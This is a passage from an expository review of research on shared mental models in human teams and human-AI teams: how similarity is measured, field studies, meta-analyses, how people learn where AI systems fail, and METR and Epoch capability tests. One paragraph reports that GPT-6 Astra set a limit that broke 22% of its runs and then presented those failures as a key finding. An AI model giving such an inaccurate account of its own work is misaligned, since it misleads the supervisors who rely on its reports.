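| a (wind) | b | b | 1/1 |
| b (battery drain) | a, c | a, c | 2/2 |
| c (early return) | b, d | b, e | 1/3 |
| d (missed person) | c, e | e | 1/2 |
| e (second search) | d | c, d | 1/2 |

The average of the last column is 0.67. Pathfinder's C, an index that many team researchers use, is an average of this kind. The same two maps can score 0.60 or 0.67 depending on the formula, so comparing raw scores from studies that used different formulas is unwise. It also helps to know what score two people would get by chance. Five concepts allow ten possible links, and two people who each picked four of them at random would average about 0.27 on the first formula.

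In a larger team, researchers usually score every pair and take the average, which can hide large differences between pairs. Lim and Klein report the scores for one team of eight soldiers, which range from 0.08 to 0.53 and average 0.27 over all 28 pairs. Two of the soldiers matched the others poorly, and without them the average rises to 0.36. Whether their poor match matters depends on what those two do in the team, which the average doesn't show.

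Questionnaire answers need a different kind of score. An agreement index measures whether members gave the same answers, while a consistency index measures whether their answers rise and fall together. If one person answers three questions with 2, 3 and 4, and another answers 3, 4 and 5, their answers are perfectly consistent even though they differ on every question.

The 2010 definition by Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen compares models by which questions both parties can answer and how far their answers agree, so it doesn't require maps. Suppose a search crew should be able to answer ten questions about its drone. If both parties can answer eight of them and give equivalent answers to six, their models overlap on 8/10 of the questions and agree on 6/8 of those. The answers can be whole sentences, provided there is a sound way to tell whether two of them are equivalent.

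This definition has a clear advantage for studying prediction, because one of the questions can be what the drone will do if the wind picks up. A link between "wind" and "early return" shows only that somebody thinks the two are related, not which causes which, and Lim and Klein list this among the limitations of their own measure. The definition also suits studies that measure overlap between people and machines, provided the machine can answer questions. But the score depends on who writes the questions, and easy questions will make almost any two parties look alike.

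### Agreement and accuracy

Similarity is how closely members' models agree with each other, while accuracy is how closely they agree with the facts or an expert. Suppose an expert on the drone maps the same five concepts. She links wind with an early return (ac), because the software brings the drone home above a certain wind speed whatever its charge. She also links wind with missed people (ad), because gusts blur the images. She links battery drain with a second search (be), because the remaining charge determines whether one is possible. Like A and B, she links missed people with a second search (de).

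She has only de in common with A, so their similarity is 1/(8 − 1), or 0.14. Her similarity with B is also 0.14. A and B agree with each other quite well, at 0.60, but each is less accurate than somebody who drew links at random. On a gusty day, they will both check the battery, find it nearly full and expect a long flight. They will make compatible plans, and both will be surprised when the drone comes home early.

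Sometimes teammates only need to agree. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* mentions the convention of passing on the right in a hallway, where any rule works as long as everyone follows it. Similarly, a team can search any strip of hillside first as long as everyone agrees which one. But whether the drone can see a person under dense trees is a matter of fact, and agreeing on the wrong answer doesn't help the team. Similarity is therefore a better guide to how well teammates can predict each other's choices than to how well they can predict a machine's failures.

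High accuracy implies high similarity, since two people who both match the expert perfectly must also match each other, but two people can have similar models that are both inaccurate. It can be hard to say what counts as accurate. Jonker and her colleagues distinguish an ideal model of the system, which may be hard to work out, from the model of a trained expert, who may be wrong. Lim and Klein used three army captains as experts, and the captains' maps had an average similarity of 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork.

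When team members have different jobs, a single accuracy score is not very informative, so Cooke and colleagues proposed scoring people separately on their own role and on their teammates' roles. Say a drone pilot and an image analyst take an exam with ten questions about each job. The pilot gets nine right about flying and four about image analysis, while the analyst gets eight right about image analysis and six about flying. They give the same answer to 11 questions, including one they both get wrong. Before seeing the results, they guess that they agreed on 16.

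| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The two people's answers with each other | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Accuracy | Everyone's answers with the correct ones | 27 of 40 (0.68) |
| Own-role accuracy | Answers about one's own job with the correct ones | 17 of 20 (0.85) |
| Others'-role accuracy | Answers about a teammate's job with the correct ones | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Knowledge distribution | Questions that at least one person gets right | 17 of 20 (0.85) |
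| Perceived mutual understanding | How far people believe they agree | 16 of 20 (0.80) |

This pair has the knowledge to do both jobs but overestimates how much it agrees. Others'-role accuracy is probably the score most relevant to whether teammates can predict each other. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Cooke and colleagues found in 1998 that teams often became less specialised and more accurate about each other's roles over time, and that this change was associated with better performance. But few researchers have used the role-specific measures, and most of the evidence concerns plain similarity.

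### Flight simulators, infantry and control towers

If the theory is right, members who are "on the same page", as *Evaluating shared mental model measures* puts it, should coordinate better and so perform better. Mathieu and his colleagues tested this with the 56 pairs of undergraduates in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. Each student rated pairs of concepts alone, and a network program calculated how closely the partners' ratings matched. Pairs with more similar models, of either the task or the team, went on to perform better and to show better team process, which is how partners work together, including how they coordinate, cooperate and communicate.

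Process fully mediated the effect of similarity on performance. Once the researchers accounted for how well a pair worked together, the similarity of its models no longer helped predict how well it performed. The result fits the theory well, although 56 pairs is a small sample for detecting a modest direct effect.

In a follow-up, *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (2005), Mathieu and colleagues had 70 undergraduate teams fly missions on a PC-based simulator. Sharing a task model again went with better performance, but this time team process explained only part of the relationship. Sharing a team model had no significant effect by itself and helped only when the shared model was also good. The researchers judged quality by comparing the students' models with those of several experts, whose models differed, which allowed for more than one good way to understand teamwork.

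Lim and Klein studied the question outside the laboratory, in 71 infantry teams in the Singapore Army. The army had randomly assigned recruits to teams of seven or eight and given them all the same training. The soldiers rated the pairs of statements ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, the teams spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, such as laying an ambush or evacuating casualties, and assessors rated how efficiently and how well the teams did each one.

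Teams whose members had more similar mental models got better ratings. The correlation was 0.29 for taskwork models and 0.21 for teamwork models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Accuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings, at 0.42 for taskwork and 0.23 for teamwork. After allowing for differences between the three battalions, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained another 19% of the variation in performance. Teamwork models explained 10% in a separate analysis.

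Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate, as the drone example suggests, but they found no sign of this. Their result is weak evidence against the idea, because similarity varied little between teams. The average was only 0.20, and most teams were within a few hundredths of that. Similarity and accuracy were also correlated (0.57 for taskwork), so probably few teams had members who agreed on something badly wrong.

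These maps also may not have measured the knowledge that soldiers use to predict each other. The statements described teams like theirs in general, and one of the 14 in each set was that the team is highly effective. A soldier who linked trust closely with open communication was expressing a theory of good teamwork, but he may not have known which of his teammates was a poor shot or tended to freeze under fire.

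In another field test, Mathieu and colleagues studied 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams who worked in towers on land. Teams that shared task models were more effective. Sharing team models made no difference by itself, but the two kinds of model interacted, and sharing both went with greater effectiveness. The researchers traced the effect of task models to collective efficacy, a team's belief in its own ability. This suggests that a team may perform better because its members are confident, as well as because they can predict one another.

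Shared taskwork models predicted performance more consistently than shared teamwork models in these studies. Lim and Klein had speculated that teamwork models might matter more in the field than in the laboratory, because real tasks are less predictable. The results from the towers don't support this, and even among the soldiers, taskwork models correlated more strongly with performance. Perhaps tower procedures already tell controllers most of what they need to know about each other, but the tower study did not test this.

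### What the studies show together

To pool results like these, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus started with 225 studies and kept the 23 that compared members' models with each other and reported enough data. These covered 1,511 groups and about 5,700 people. Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are, so DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus corrected each one upwards. The number of studies behind each figure is in brackets.

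| How researchers measured similarity | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| Similarity ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Networks made with Pathfinder | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |

These correlations are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that a team with above-average similarity has about a 61% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation with performance is fairly stable across settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that its true value lies between 0.22 and 0.44 in 80% of them. For process, the same range is −0.06 to 0.50, so in some settings similarity may not go with better teamwork.

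How researchers measure overlap affects its correlation with team process much more than its correlation with performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that similarity predicts how a team works together only when researchers measure how people's knowledge is structured. This is reasonable, since anticipating a teammate means knowing what leads to what. But they warn against fine comparisons between methods, and the Pathfinder correlation with process comes from just three studies with 116 teams. The correlations for questionnaires average near zero but vary widely, with 80% of the true values estimated to lie between −0.52 and 0.43.

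The correlations also varied with the scoring method. Studies that used agreement indexes had correlations of −0.06 with process and 0.39 with performance, while those that used consistency indexes had correlations of 0.20 with process and 0.16 with performance. The agreement-index results were almost the same as the questionnaire results, probably because many of the same studies are in both groups. If so, it is unclear whether the questionnaires or the indexes were responsible for the results.

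The pooled figures also make it unlikely that similarity affects performance only through process. If it did, its correlation with performance should roughly equal its correlation with process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite 0.31 for the latter, from an earlier meta-analysis by LePine and colleagues. The product is 0.22 × 0.31, or about 0.07, and using the Pathfinder figure for process gives 0.10, while the observed correlation is 0.33.

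These figures come from different sets of studies, so the calculation is rough, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Shared models may improve teamwork in ways that observers fail to record. For example, a searcher who silently leaves a fresh battery where her colleague will need it may not appear to be coordinating. Alternatively, some other factor, such as general ability, may produce both similar models and good performance.

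DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's larger meta-analysis pooled 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 groups. The similarity of teammates' mental models correlated with team performance at 0.30, the accuracy of those models at 0.34, and transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, at 0.44. So having the same knowledge as one's teammates seems to help less than knowing which of them has the knowledge one lacks.

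Action teams, such as combat units, do physical work under time pressure. In the larger meta-analysis, the correlation between similar, accurate models and performance was 0.25 in these teams, compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. This is awkward for the theory, because Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues had expert crews in mind, so one would expect such models to matter most in action teams. The correlations with process were in the expected order, at 0.33 in action teams and 0.15 in decision-making teams. Perhaps good coordination affects the outcome of combat less than luck or the enemy does, but this is only a guess.

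### What a correlation leaves open

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers measured how similar the members' models were and how well the team performed, without manipulating either. The correlation may arise because similar models improve performance, because good teamwork makes models more similar, or because another factor does both.

There are good reasons to expect the second of these. People who work together smoothly see and hear more of the same things and have more chances to learn how their colleagues think. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote Kozlowski and Ilgen's summary of the loop: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process." Measuring models before performance, as Lim and Klein did, helps only a little. The jungle exercise could not have shaped maps that soldiers made three weeks earlier, but ten weeks of living and training together could have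 shaped both the maps and their performance.

Ability is an obvious candidate for the third explanation. Capable people learn the job faster, so their mental models come closer to the expert's and therefore to each other's. They would also perform better even if they couldn't predict what their teammates would do. Random assignment in the Singapore Army makes large differences in ability between teams less likely, but some teams will still have had more capable recruits by chance.

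Assessors may also inflate the correlation. An assessor who watches soldiers move in step without talking may be impressed and give them high marks. In the larger meta-analysis, similarity correlated 0.37 with subjective judgments of performance and 0.25 with objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed. The difference is consistent with this bias, but it could also arise because objective scores depend more on things outside a team's control.

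A correlation also cannot show how much a team would gain by making its members' models more alike. To find that out, researchers would have to change only the similarity, which is very difficult. Cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs, usually makes their models more similar but also gives each person more knowledge. For instance, the experiment by Volpe and colleagues showed that knowing a partner's job helped, but it did not show that it helped by making the partners' models match.

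A straight-line relationship is also little evidence for or against Klimoski and Mohammed's warning that models can overlap too much. The real teams in Lim and Klein's study had an average similarity of 0.20, which was far too low to test that warning.

### Whether coordination lies in knowledge or in interaction

Nancy Cooke, who led the 2000 review of ways to measure team knowledge, later raised a more basic objection. She and her colleagues developed a theory of interactive team cognition, which they set out in full in 2013. According to *Team Cognition as Interaction*, the theory places team cognition in the interactions among members rather than in the knowledge each of them has. It treats team cognition as something a team does in a particular setting, so researchers have to measure it in the team as a whole rather than average the scores from questionnaires that members filled in individually.

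Everyone in two drone crews could get full marks on an exam about the drone and each other's jobs, yet one crew could still coordinate badly. In the first crew, the analyst tells the pilot about a gap in the images while the drone can still easily turn back, but in the second, the analyst mentions it ten minutes later. The crews would score the same on every measure of knowledge, so researchers would need a record of who told whom what, and when, to detect the second crew's poor coordination.

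Cooke and others developed these ideas largly with three-person crews flying simulated uninhabited aircraft. They first tried to improve the measures of team knowledge. In *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge*, Cooke, Kiekel and Helm called the existing measures overly simplistic and tested new ones on 11 crews over ten missions, alongside measures of process and performance. Later work moved further from knowledge. *Team coordination dynamics* contrasts its approach with the "aggregate-static" view of coordination that it attributes to research on shared mental models. It tracks a crew's coordination from moment to moment with a single number, and examines how the pattern changed in a second session, when the researchers varied how familiar crew members were with one another.

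If coordination depends on matching knowledge, team members should learn about each other's jobs, as they do in cross-training, but if it depends on interaction, they should practise interacting under varied conditions. In perturbation training, instructors disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating while its members are still learning the task. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), which covers both methods, argues that these disruptions give teams experience of interacting that they can apply in new situations.

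This is a good reason to train teams that way, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A pilot whose radio link keeps failing in practice also learns about a teammate, namely what the analyst does when messages stop arriving. The training may work partly because it improves people's team models, especially the strategic knowledge that Stout and colleagues thought most useful when conditions change. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that teams trained with disruptions adapt better even when their members can predict each other no better than before.

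The larger meta-analysis also offers defenders of shared mental models some support, but less than it first appears to. Behavioural process and team cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%. If knowledge merely reflected interaction, it should have added little. However, "cognition" in that analysis included transactive memory as well as mental models, and most of the process measures were broad, unlike the moment-by-moment records that Cooke and her colleagues want. A finer measure of interaction might have accounted for some of the 6.8 percentage points that cognition added.

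The two views are easier to reconcile if knowledge and interaction each make the other more useful. In *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, teams used a construction planning program, and those that worked well together made better plans. The benefit was larger for teams whose members had similar models of teamwork. On this account, a shared model makes a message more useful to its recipient. For example, a pilot who already knows which way an analyst will want to turn needs only a brief warning from the analyst about a gap in the images.

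Knowledge is also needed to explain cases where people have had no chance to interact, such as drivers who meet on a highway. A history of interaction could explain how two people who have driven in convoy for years manage a diversion that neither expected. Both sides might accept a measure of knowledge in which the team answers the questions or draws the map together. Cooke recommended this in 2004, but 18 years later *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* found that very few researchers had done it.

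## How people learn what a machine can do and when it fails

On her first day with a search drone, a rescue worker has hardly any mental model of it for researchers to compare with anything. She will build one from what people tell her about the drone, what she sees it do, and what she would expect of a person doing the same job.

### Instructions, experience and analogy

Instructions are quick, and they can cover failures so rare that she might not see one for years, but somebody has to know about the failures first. A user of the old online route planners could work out from their design that they would never find the least confusing route. Failures are harder to work out this way for software that learns from examples. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that even the developers have to test such a system to find out what it has learned.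 They can then give users "behavior descriptions" of how the system performs on particular subgroups of cases. For the drone, a description might be that it finds nearly everyone on open ground but misses many people under dense trees.

Knowing how a machine works is less help in predicting its failures than one might expect. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played an online game with an AI agent as their partner and then answered questions about it. Those who won more often had better estimates of what the agent could do. The paper proposes that understanding the technology is not enough, and that people also need to study how the agent behaves. (Players may have won because they understood the agent, or come to understand it by playing well.)

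People can learn that behaviour directly from experience, but only slowly. Suppose the drone fails on one in 20 cases of a certain kind. A worker who has watched it handle ten such cases has about a 60% chance of having seen no failures. She also learns only from the outcomes she hears about. If the drone flies over an unconscious man and reports nothing, she may never find out that he was there. And if she stops sending it over the wood because it did badly there, she won't notice when a new version does better.

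People fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine by reasoning from what they or their colleagues would do. People who can do something hard can usually do easier things of the same kind. For example, someone who can spot a grey jacket at dusk can also spot a red one at noon. This reasoning works well for colleagues, but it fails for a machine if the tasks that are hard for the machine differ from those that are hard for people.

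A task's difficulty for people does not always match its difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks from METR, an organisation that rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. In that range, someone who reasons "this would take me ten times as long, so the machine will struggle" will often be wrong. Outside it, tasks became steadily harder for the AI systems as the time they take people increased, so a person's own sense of effort is still some guide.

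### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) analyses error boundaries in a simple kind of teamwork. An AI system recommends an action, a person accepts or overrides it, and the result brings a reward or a penalty. In one example, a doctor decides, with advice from a classifier, whether to put a patient in a special but costly outpatient programme.

They define the system's error boundary as a function *f* that is true for a case *x* if the system's recommendation is right and false if it is wrong. This differs from the system's decision boundary, which separates the patients it recommends for the programme from the rest. The doctor's mental model is another function, *m*, which is true when she trusts the system to be right. Its input is *x*′, the features of the case that she can see, which may differ from those the system uses. For example, she may know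 that a patient doesn't take his medicine, while the system has the latest trends in his test results.

If the doctor expects the machine's advice to be right when it is wrong (*m* true, *f* false), she accepts bad advice. If she expects it to be wrong when it is right (*m* false, *f* true), she overrides good advice or checks it unnecessarily.

Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious, or simple, if a short rule describes it, such as "the system fails for young patients with low blood pressure". The rule gets more complex if the system also fails for old patients with high blood pressure. They call a boundary non-stochastic, or consistent, if the system always fails when the rule applies and never fails otherwise. They also expected boundaries to be harder to learn when each case has more features, because people then have more possible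 rules to consider.

A machine's errors can follow a consistent pattern and still look random to its user. Suppose a classifier goes wrong whenever a certain test result is rising, but the doctor using it sees only age and blood pressure. She may get good advice for one patient and bad advice for another who looks the same to her.

### Learning where Marvin fails

To see how people learn a boundary, Bansal and colleagues had them play an online game. Players had to decide whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and players could either accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. A randomly generated rule determined which objects were defective. Players were not supposed to learn this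 rule, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting earns an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents. A player should therefore accept when *p* is below 20% and compute when it is higher.

As players learned, their earnings moved closer to those of someone who knew when Marvin failed. For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red one and started overriding Marvin on small red circles. This rule was too narrow, so she was surprised when she lost more on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and after that overrode small circles of either colour. A rule can also be too broad, as when a player distrusts Marvin on all small shapes.

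Teams earned more when one combination of features described Marvin's failures (such as red squares) than when two did (red squares and small circles). They generally earned less when players had more features to consider. But for a given number of features, teams did better when the rule describing the failures named more of them, because the rule then covered a narrower set of failures. So a longer rule isn't always worse, but having to remember several separate kinds of failure seems to lower earnings.

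The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin followed the rule. In three versions, Marvin failed 100%, 85% or 70% of the time when the rule applied and never when it didn't. The share of players who chose correctly rose over time in all three, although players found it harder to trust Marvin when its failures were less consistent. In another version, Marvin failed 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it didn't, and the share of correct choices stayed close to 50%.

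This is a surprisingly poor result, because the best strategy was the same in every version. A 15% chance of error is below the 20% threshold, so players should still have accepted when the rule didn't apply and computed when it did. This would have matched Marvin's successes and failures 85% of the time. But accepting when the rule didn't apply earned an average of only 1 cent here, compared with 4 in the other versions, so players had much less to gain from learning the rule. Each unexpected loss of 16 cents would also have looked like evidence against the rule.

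The game involves little besides learning the boundary. Real doctors also have their own expertise, and their checks take time and can give the wrong answer. Each condition had only 25 people, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. That may have excluded some people who tried to learn the boundary and couldn't, so the results may overstate how well people learn it.

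*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. It also treats a human-AI team's performance as dependent on both accuracy and the person's ability to detect errors and understand how the system behaves.

### Why a better machine can make a worse team

Making a machine more accurate can do harm if the new version fails on cases where people have learned to trust it. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions with a machine that errs on 20 of them. She knows which kind of case it gets wrong, so she checks those 20 and accepts the other 80. A new version errs on only 15, but 10 of these are of a kind she has learned to accept. If she carries on as before, she will accept 10 errors, up from none.

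The table adds what she would earn at Marvin's rates.

| | Old machine | New machine, old habits | New machine, once she has learned its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Cases she checks | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Errors she accepts | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.40 |

The machine's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 90%, assuming that her checks are always right. She also wastes 15 of her 20 checks on cases the new machine gets right. Until she learns the new boundary, she earns $2 less per 100 decisions than she did with the old machine. After that she earns 20 cents more per 100, so she needs 1,000 decisions with her new habits to make up the loss from every 100 she made with the old ones.

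The update harms her because she knew the old machine well. A colleague who accepts every recommendation would have earned nothing with the old machine, since 80 gains of 4 cents cancel 20 losses of 16 cents, but he earns $1 with the new one.

In a companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the same six researchers measured how compatible an update is with what users have learned. Their score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old machine was right in 80 cases and the new one is right in 70 of those, so the score is 70/80, or 87.5%. They found that a more accurate but incompatible update can hurt a team's performance.

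Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures its errors. To preserve users' expectations, developers add a penalty for new errors:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ makes the new model less likely to get these cases wrong, but may reduce its accuracy elsewhere. That can be worthwhile. A version that errs on 18 cases, all among the 20 that the woman already checks, is less accurate than the one that errs on 15, but she accepts none of its errors and earns $3.20 from the first day.

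The compatibility score is only a rough guide to the harm, because it counts every case the old version got right, even those where nobody relied on it. If the woman had always double-checked the 10 cases for some other reason, the score would still be 87.5%, but the update would do no harm. To predict the harm more precisely, developers would need to know *m* as well as *f*.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that people choosing between models consider how easy each model's failures are to learn. They think easier-to-learn failures can often justify a small loss of accuracy.

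### From one answer to the next task

A player predicting Marvin's next failure has only a few features to consider, such as size and colour. A language model's user can ask it about anything, and no list of features tells them which questions are alike. For example, a user who has seen it translate a contract correctly has to decide whether to trust it with a tax question.

People use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to judge where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. They collected 19,000 examples of such judgments across 79 tasks from two standard tests of language models. People generalised in consistent ways, and software could predict their judgments.

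The models did not always perform well where people expected them to. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. In an invented example, a small model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Its users have seen it fail often, so they trust it on only 40, and it gets 2 of those wrong. A large model gets 85 of the same 100 questions right, and its users are so impressed that they trust it on 90, of which it gets 13 wrong.

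If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, the large model scores 64 and the small one 36. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the small model leads by 30 to 25. The small model moves ahead when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 3.5 points. The large model is better at answering the questions, but its users get a worse idea of when to stop trusting it.

Agents carry out work in several steps using files, applications and the web, so users also have to predict what an agent will do on the way to an answer. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give an example from programming in their proposal for the workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers use a .gitignore file to list files that their version-control software should ignore, such as those containing passwords. A user may wrongly believe that a coding agent cannot read the listed files either,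 and so send private data to the company that runs the agent. This mistaken belief can cause harm even if the agent does the programming perfectly.

Research on how people understand agents is recent, and its results are hard to compare because researchers elicit users' mental models in many ways, as they do with human teams. Sanchez and colleagues cite, among others, Brachman and colleagues (2025), who studied what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, and Petridis and colleagues (2026), who studied how people communicate long pieces of work to humans and to AI. For interpredictability, the most useful tests seem to be those in which users predict what the agent will do, because a user can describe an agent fluently and still be wrong about its next action.

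### Where the boundary lies in late 2026

Even a good understanding of today's AI systems will soon be out of date. METR summarises a system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original plot, an eightfold increase in a year. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Someone who last tried these systems a year ago will probably check a lot of work that no longer needs checking.

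Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. This is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

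The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who knew only that GPT-6 Astra was good at coding would have had little reason to check for this mistake.

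Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high place on the index doesn't mean a model's work can go unchecked.

Overall scores can also hide differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

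A useful summary is that AI systems do well when software can check the answer and badly when the work needs judgment, but this rule has exceptions on both sides. GPT-6 Astra made its mistake with the limit in work that involved a lot of code, while Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, saw creativity and judgment in a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt. The boundary is therefore two-sided, which is the kind that players in the Marvin game could hardly learn.

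Attempts to find a better rule have had little success. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several ideas about which task properties correlate with AI success and found little or no support for any. The author attributes this mostly to limits of the data and method, but also came to think that AI's strengths are harder to describe in terms of simple, measurable properties. Mollick has a similar impression from using the models, and writes that their unevenness is harder to describe because it is no longer a matter of simple errors.

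### What an average success rate predicts

An average success rate is useful for planning a large batch of work. If the tasks resemble those in the test, someone who gives an AI system 100 tasks at its time horizon should expect about 50 failures and set aside time to deal with them. The average is much less useful for deciding whether to check the next task.

A 50% success rate can cover some tasks that a system always completes, some that it never completes, and some that it completes only sometimes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

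These figures show how much a user can learn from a single trial. Assume that the system succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Before any trial, its chance of success on a task is 50%. If it succeeds once, the chance that it will succeed again on the same task is

(1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 5/6

or about 83%. After one failure, the chance is only 17%. After three successes in a row, it is 94%.

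People who repeat much the same job can soon find out whether they can rely on the machine for it. But a success on one task changes the odds for a different task only if the two are alike in ways that affect the machine's performance. If they are unrelated, the machine's chance of succeeding at the new task is still 50%. A user who trusts the machine more after the first success is relying on their generalisation function, and Vafa and colleagues found that people make mistakes when they generalise in this way.

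An average can also measure something other than success on whole tasks. The 65% in Epoch's tests is the share of requirements met, and Hong and colleagues say that all of the work would have needed revision or been rejected. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

The tasks behind an average may also be easier than the user's own. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and found that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The measurements are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026),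 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human task times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of 10 hours might really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

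## How machines show their status, intentions and limits

People often can't tell from a machine's record whether it will manage the next task, but what it shows while it works may still give them some warning. Airline cockpits are the classic example of machines that show too little. An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route almost by itself, and in some situations it has left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next.

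The pilots wanted a description, an explanation and a prediction, the three things Rouse and Morris thought mental models were for. Even a pilot who knows the system well can't predict its next action without seeing its current mode and the instructions programmed into it.

### Ten challenges

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich discussed the cockpit problem while setting out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The table groups them by what they require of a machine.

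| What the machine has to do | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint work | Keep to a Basic Compact; negotiate goals; plan and act in a way that leaves room for give and take |
| Understand its partners | Model their intentions and actions; interpret their signals |
| Let partners anticipate and redirect it | Be predictable; reveal its status and intentions; be directable |
| Save its partners time and effort | Help to manage attention; keep down the cost of coordinating |

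Klein and his co-authors wanted people and machines to be able to predict each other. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together. Bureaucracies with high staff turnover can't rely on that experience, so they use fixed procedures instead. Someone whose software changes every few months has a similar problem, because what she learned about the old version may not apply to the new one. She has to depend more on rules that updates don't change, such as a fixed limit on what an agent may do, and on what the agent shows her at the time.

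Klein and his co-authors wanted agents to show many things, including their goals, their abilities, what has changed and what they are about to do. This conflicts with the common advice to designers to build automation that people barely notice. Such automation is pleasant while it works, but people who never notice it have no mental model to use when it stops working. An agent that adapts to its user has even more to show because its behaviour keeps changing.

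Putting information on a display doesn't ensure that anyone sees it, and common ground requires assurance that others have seen it. During an Army exercise that researchers observed, somebody entered a critical event into a large shared display. The brigade commander wasn't sure that one of his staff had noticed, and the technology gave him no way to check, so he called the staff member.

Signals also take time and effort. A coordinator with 20 drones that each report every two minutes gets a report every six seconds, and most of them only confirm that nothing has changed. Klein and his co-authors thought that machines should fit their signals to the operator's needs, rather than make the operator adapt to them. The National Academies describe a shared display with filters as one way to do this for human teammates with different roles. An officer who plans flights could turn on a filter to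 see how the weather affects troops on the ground, and turn it off when she doesn't need it.

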